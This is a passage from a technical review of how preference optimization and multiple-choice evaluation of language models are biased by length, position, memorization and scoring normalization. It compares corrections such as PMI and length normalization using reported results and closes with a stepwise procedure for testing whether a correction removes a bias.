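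*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The *margin* is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. If the margin is −3 under the reference model and −1 under the trained model, the difference is +2, and the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly. But the trained model is still 2.7 times as likely to write the rejected response as the preferred one. With $\beta = 1$, the pair's weight in training has also fallen from 0.5 to 0.12, so DPO does little more to fix the error.

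Such pairs are common. Yuan and colleagues found that even a reference model already trained on preferences gave the rejected response a higher probability on about 45% of pairs in UltraFeedback. In experiments by Liu and colleagues with $\beta = 0.1$, the Mistral model's implicit reward ranked 71.8% of new pairs correctly, but the model's own likelihood ranked only 49.5%. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.005 raised the likelihood's accuracy to 70.4%, but the AlpacaEval score was then 12.4, compared with 16.3 at the best setting.

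The length penalty in summed log-probabilities may explain part of this gap, but not all of it. *SimPO* averaged the log-probability over tokens and still found that the likelihood ranking agreed with the reward ranking on only about half of the training pairs.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, derive when the error persists. If $\Delta r$ is the preferred response's advantage in true reward, the best model under the penalized objective has the margin

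$$\delta^* = \delta_{\rm ref} + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}.$$

With a reference margin of −3, a reward advantage of 0.2 and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal model's margin is $-3 + 0.2/0.1 = -1$, so even perfect training would leave the rejected response more probable. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO matches reinforcement learning only if the optimal model favors the preferred response on every pair. But by their formula, reinforcement learning with the same penalty also ends at −1, so the wrong ranking seems to come from the penalty for moving away from the reference model, which both methods share.

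Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to treat the reference margin as zero whenever it is negative, which raises the weight in the example to 0.73. In a direct comparison on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this increased the share of pairs that the model's own likelihood ranked correctly from 55.9% to 60.4%. They acknowledge that the change can amplify mistakes in the data when the reference model is right and the human label is wrong. The method also requires knowing which response people preferred, so it can improve training but can't correct the grade of a new pair.

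## Testing whether a correction removed the bias

Researchers also disagree about how to tell whether a correction has worked. Most report average accuracy, but a correction can raise the average while leaving much of the bias in place, or remove most of the bias while barely changing the average. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to separate the test items where the bias favors the right answer from those where it favors a wrong one.

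### What an average conceals

*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, the October 2026 study of vision-language models, did this with photographs of birds and dogs. Each question had four options describing different species or breeds. GPT-4o rewrote the options in four versions: all long, all short, a short correct option among long wrong ones, and a long correct option among short wrong ones. The correct option kept the same position throughout.

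The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL 7B. The gap is accuracy when the right option was longer minus accuracy when it was shorter, and the last column gives the change in the average of these two accuracies. In half of the tests, the options named the species or breed as well as describing it.

| Questions | Score | Right option shorter | Right option longer | Gap | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
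| Birds, no names | Uncorrected | 26.6% | 93.4% | 66.8 | |
| | PMI | 46.5% | 74.5% | 28.0 | +0.5 |
| | Length-normalized | 41.9% | 85.8% | 43.9 | +3.9 |
| Dogs, no names | Uncorrected | 33.2% | 90.8% | 57.6 | |
| | PMI | 48.5% | 73.5% | 25.0 | −1.0 |
| | Length-normalized | 48.5% | 82.3% | 33.8 | +3.4 |
| Birds, with names | Uncorrected | 50.7% | 93.9% | 43.2 | |
| | PMI | 69.1% | 75.7% | 6.6 | +0.1 |
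| | Length-normalized | 64.7% | 89.2% | 24.5 | +4.7 |
| Dogs, with names | Uncorrected | 58.8% | 93.3% | 34.5 | |
| | PMI | 69.7% | 78.5% | 8.8 | −2.0 |
| | Length-normalized | 67.0% | 86.7% | 19.7 | +0.8 |

PMI closed 57% to 85% of the gap, and length normalization closed 34% to 43%. But length normalization had the higher average accuracy in all four tests, so an evaluator who chose by that measure would have picked the correction that left more of the bias.

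The average changes so little because a preference for long options raises accuracy on one set of questions and lowers it on the other. On birds without names, the uncorrected model got 64.9% when the options were all long and 61.0% when they were all short, with lengths about equal in each case. If length had no influence, its accuracy on the two unequal sets should be somewhere near those figures. Its average over the unequal sets was 60.0%, so removing the bias completely would probably have raised it by only about three points. On dogs without names, the same estimate gives a fall of about one point. These estimates are rough because a longer description also contains more detail.

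The average also depends on the mix of questions. If the right option is the shorter one in a share $w$ of them, the change in average accuracy is

$$\Delta = w\,\Delta_{\rm short} + (1-w)\,\Delta_{\rm long}.$$

On birds without names, PMI gained 19.9 points when the right option was shorter and lost 18.9 when it was longer. With the same model and correction, PMI would therefore gain about 12 points on a benchmark where the right option is shorter in 80% of questions, and lose about 11 on one where it is shorter in 20%.

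A smaller gap can also be misleading. The researchers found that the preference for long options emerges partway through the model's layers, the successive stages of its computation. They therefore tried a rule that returned to the early layers' answer whenever it differed from the final answer in a way related to length. On birds without names, this raised accuracy from 26.6% to 45.5% when the right option was shorter, but cut it from 93.4% to 24.7% when it was longer. The gap went from 66.8 to −20.8 points, which is smaller in size, but the bias had reversed and average accuracy had fallen from 60.0% to 35.1%. A test in which the right option was always shorter would have shown only the 19-point gain.

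Another method asked the model about each option separately and chose the one with the highest probability of "Yes". On birds with names, this nearly eliminated the gap, with accuracy of 69.1% when the right option was shorter and 70.4% when it was longer. But accuracy fell on questions where length was no guide, from 76.1% to 71.2% when all the options were long and from 74.3% to 68.6% when all were short. The study gives no equal-length results for PMI or length normalization, which narrowed the gap but may have lowered accuracy on such questions by a similar amount.

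### Hiding the question

If a model can find the right answer without seeing the question, its score on the full test may have little to do with understanding. Holtzman and colleagues included their question-free baseline for this reason and called it a "sanity check" on whether a scoring method uses the question.

On BoolQ, with the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, the baseline scored 62.2%, higher than both raw scoring (58.5%) and PMI (53.5%), so neither method gave evidence that the model was making good use of the question. Scores far below chance are also informative. On CommitmentBank, which has three labels, the baseline scored 8.9% with all four sizes of GPT-3, presumably because each model always chose the same rare label. Such a strong preference can distort the full test even though it rarely produces a right answer.

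The baseline scores each option alone, so it can't detect a clue that appears only when the options are side by side. It also can't test PMI or NPSQ, because any correction of this kind will pass a test that uses the correction's own baseline as the empty condition.

Listing the options but removing the question addresses the first blind spot. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, ran this test on 17 open base models, from 4 to 72 billion parameters, and six benchmarks. Most models did far better than the 25% expected from guessing. InternLM-2.5 7B scored 74.9% on HellaSwag without the scene and 89.2% with it. Qwen2 72B scored above 50% on four of the six benchmarks.

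They then tested three explanations:

- **Position.** Shuffling the options made almost no difference. On ARC-Challenge, the average over all models went from 38.4% to 38.2%, so a habit of choosing certain positions can't explain the results.
- **Popular answers.** The researchers kept each right option and replaced the wrong ones with wrong options from other questions. Qwen2 72B fell from 48.8% to 35.3% on MMLU. A model that simply recognized popular answers should have kept choosing them.
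- **Memorized test items.** They trained Llama 2 7B on questions from 15 MMLU subjects. Its option-only accuracy rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on those subjects, and from 27.7% to 36.5% on 15 others.

Cao and colleagues conclude that memorization is the main cause. The training experiment shows that memorizing test items can produce high option-only scores, but it doesn't show how much the published models had memorized. The replacement test is also ambiguous, because new wrong options break up a memorized set but also remove any flaws in the original ones that gave the answer away.

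Flawed options seem to matter in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026), a study of 11,990 questions from Ukraine's examinations for judges. Ovcharov found no sign that models had memorized the questions. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right option is to perform "minor" everyday transactions. A wrong one replaces "minor" with "various", which isn't legal language, so someone who knows the civil code can reject it without reading the question. An option-only test can therefore show that a model didn't need the question, but not whether it relied on memory, a flaw in the options or knowledge of the subject.

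A model's preference for one answer position can also look like evidence of a clue in the options. Llama 3.1 8B chose A on 92% of the examination questions and scored 29.2% without seeing them, mainly because A was right more than a quarter of the time. Ovcharov corrects for this by putting the right option in each of the four positions in turn. Suppose a model ignores content and chooses A 92% of the time, B 4%, and C and D 2% each. Its accuracy is then 92% when the right option is at A, 4% at B, and 2% at C or D. These percentages sum to 100%, so they average 25%. An average above that must come from the content of the options.

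After accounting for position bias, four of 18 models still did much better than chance: GPT-5.6 by 26.5 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 24.0, GPT-5.4 by 10.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 8.1. The other 14 were within 3.1 points of chance.

Deleting the questions that a model can answer from the options alone works only for that model. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 each set of options in eight random orders, without the question, and discarded any question it got right at least five times. On the 8,128 remaining questions, Haiku scored 20.4% from the options alone, while GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. A weak model's failure on this test is therefore little evidence that a stronger model will also fail.

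Filtering with many models, by contrast, can remove too many questions. Cao and colleagues deleted every question that any model in their pool got right, without seeing the question itself, in at least two of four shuffles. A model guessing at random would reach that threshold on 26% of questions, so a pool of 17 models is likely to discard many sound ones. One Chinese benchmark had too few questions left to use. Average accuracy on the full HellaSwag task fell by 22.8 points after filtering, but some fall was almost inevitable, because models usually also get the deleted questions right when they can see them.

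Tests with more than one kind of input need more than one such control. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish vision-language benchmark, removes the image in one run and the question in another. An evaluator can then see whether a model is succeeding with the text alone or with only the image and the options.

### Choosing a score in advance

*OLMES* (2024; conference version 2025) addresses a different problem. It is an evaluation standard meant to make published scores comparable. Scores for Llama 2 13B on ARC-Challenge had ranged from 48.8% to 67.6% because developers used different formats, examples and normalizations. For the cloze format, the standard fixes one normalization per dataset. The table shows how many of 15 base models did best with each normalization method.

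| Dataset | Raw | Per character | Per token | PMI | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | PMI |
| ARC-Challenge | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 | PMI |
| CommonsenseQA | 1 | 5 | 1 | 8 | PMI |
| MMLU | 0 | 7 | 0 | 8 | Per character |
| PIQA | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 | Per character |
| ARC-Easy | 1 | 13 | 1 | 0 | Per character |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 0 | 13 | 1 | 1 | Per character |
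| HellaSwag | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 | Per character |
| BoolQ | 7 | 7 | 0 | 1 | Raw |
| WinoGrande (who or what a sentence refers to) | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Raw |

Most of these choices were based on accuracy, but not all. On MMLU, PMI was best for one more model than character normalization, but the standard uses character normalization, which takes less compute. On BoolQ, character normalization matters only because "yes" has one more letter than "no", which the researchers regard as an accident. The count of 15 for raw scoring on WinoGrande is a tie among the methods, because the scored text is the same for both options, as in the flipped COPA test.

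Using the same normalization for every model reduced accuracy only slightly. On average, it came within 1.1 points of each model's best normalization on BoolQ, and within 0.6 points on the other datasets. Fixing the method in this way also stops developers from picking whichever correction gives their own model the highest score. But a method that agrees most often with the answer key may do so because its bias matches the key, as in the bird and dog questions.

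*OLMES* also runs both the cloze and lettered formats and keeps the higher score, to avoid penalizing a model for a format it can't handle. The lettered accuracy of one OLMo 7B model on MMLU stayed near chance until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, while its cloze score was already rising. Llama 3 70B, by contrast, scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge in the lettered format and 69.0% in the cloze format. But keeping the higher score means that two models' scores can come from different formats, with different biases.

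### Judging a test by how it behaves

Qian and colleagues judge an evaluation setup by whether it gives a clear signal during training, regardless of how high the scores are. They measure three properties across a series of *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved as training proceeds:

- **Monotonicity** is the rank correlation between the amount of training and the score.
- **Separation from chance** is the best model's final score minus the chance score, divided by the typical variation over the last five checkpoints.
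- **Ranking stability** is how similarly the setup ranks the models at neighboring checkpoints, ignoring the earliest part of training.

They then compare pairs of setups that differ in one choice and count how often each choice wins. The win rates given earlier come from this count. With the 26 small models, character normalization won 55% of comparisons overall, and PMI won 66% on separation from chance. With the three larger models, PMI's win rate on separation from chance fell to 17%.

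Qian and colleagues computed the prior for PMI with an empty context instead of a domain premise, which may have hurt PMI's results. PMI might do better with a stub such as "Answer:". The results for larger models come from only three models, so they treat the difference as suggestive.

Their most striking result comes from ranking six Norwegian models, trained on different text collections, under two setups. One used the cloze format, raw log-probabilities and accuracy. The other used the lettered format, character normalization and the probability of the right answer. The setups also rescaled and averaged the scores differently. The two rankings had a Kendall's $\tau$ of −0.6, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, so they ordered 12 of the 15 pairs of models differently. The model trained on the MADLAD-400 collection came first under one setup and last under the other,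 so a developer choosing training data could have reached opposite conclusions about that collection.

Normalization probably had little to do with the reversal. The letters A to D are all the same length, so dividing by characters can't change which one scores highest. The format, the measure of success and the averaging are more likely causes, but the example doesn't separate their effects.

Qian and colleagues warn that a setup can do well on all three measures without being a valid test of quality. Suppose every right answer in a benchmark is long and the score favors long answers. Accuracy could rise steadily, stay far above chance and rank models consistently, even if much of that accuracy came from length.

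Their preferred measure of success, the probability of the right answer, has a related weakness. It won 93% of its comparisons on the small models and 63% on the larger ones, and it rises smoothly as a model improves, but it ignores the wrong options. A model could therefore score higher just by learning to predict that kind of wording, even if the probability of the wrong options rose just as much.

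The measures can also improve because of an artifact. When a test has several prompts, the best of their noisy scores is higher than the average even if the model has learned almost nothing. Using the best score instead of the average improved separation from chance in 80% of 672 comparisons, but the best prompt was already 3.0 points above the average at the first checkpoint, compared with 5.3 points at the end of training.

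### A testing procedure

These designs can be combined into a short test of any correction to multiple-choice scores:

1. Choose one suspected confound, such as length. Write versions of each question in which it favors the right option, favors the wrong options, and favors neither. Keep the right option in the same position.
2. Choose the correction's settings, such as $\lambda$ or the placeholder, on separate questions. Fix them before the test.
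3. Report accuracy on each version before and after the correction. The gap between the first two versions should shrink toward zero without changing sign, and accuracy on the neutral version should not fall.
4. Hide the question, list the options, and move the right one through every position. Compare the average with chance, again before and after the correction. Don't use the correction's own baseline as the empty condition. If accuracy stays above chance, read some of the questions to see whether the clue is a flaw or real knowledge.
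5. Repeat the test on another dataset and on a stronger model. Bhatt and Ivanova found that corrections seldom kept their benefit when they moved to a new model or dataset.

A judge of free text has no list of options, so the fourth step doesn't apply. Paraphrases of the same response, or equally correct responses of different lengths, can replace the matched versions in the first step.
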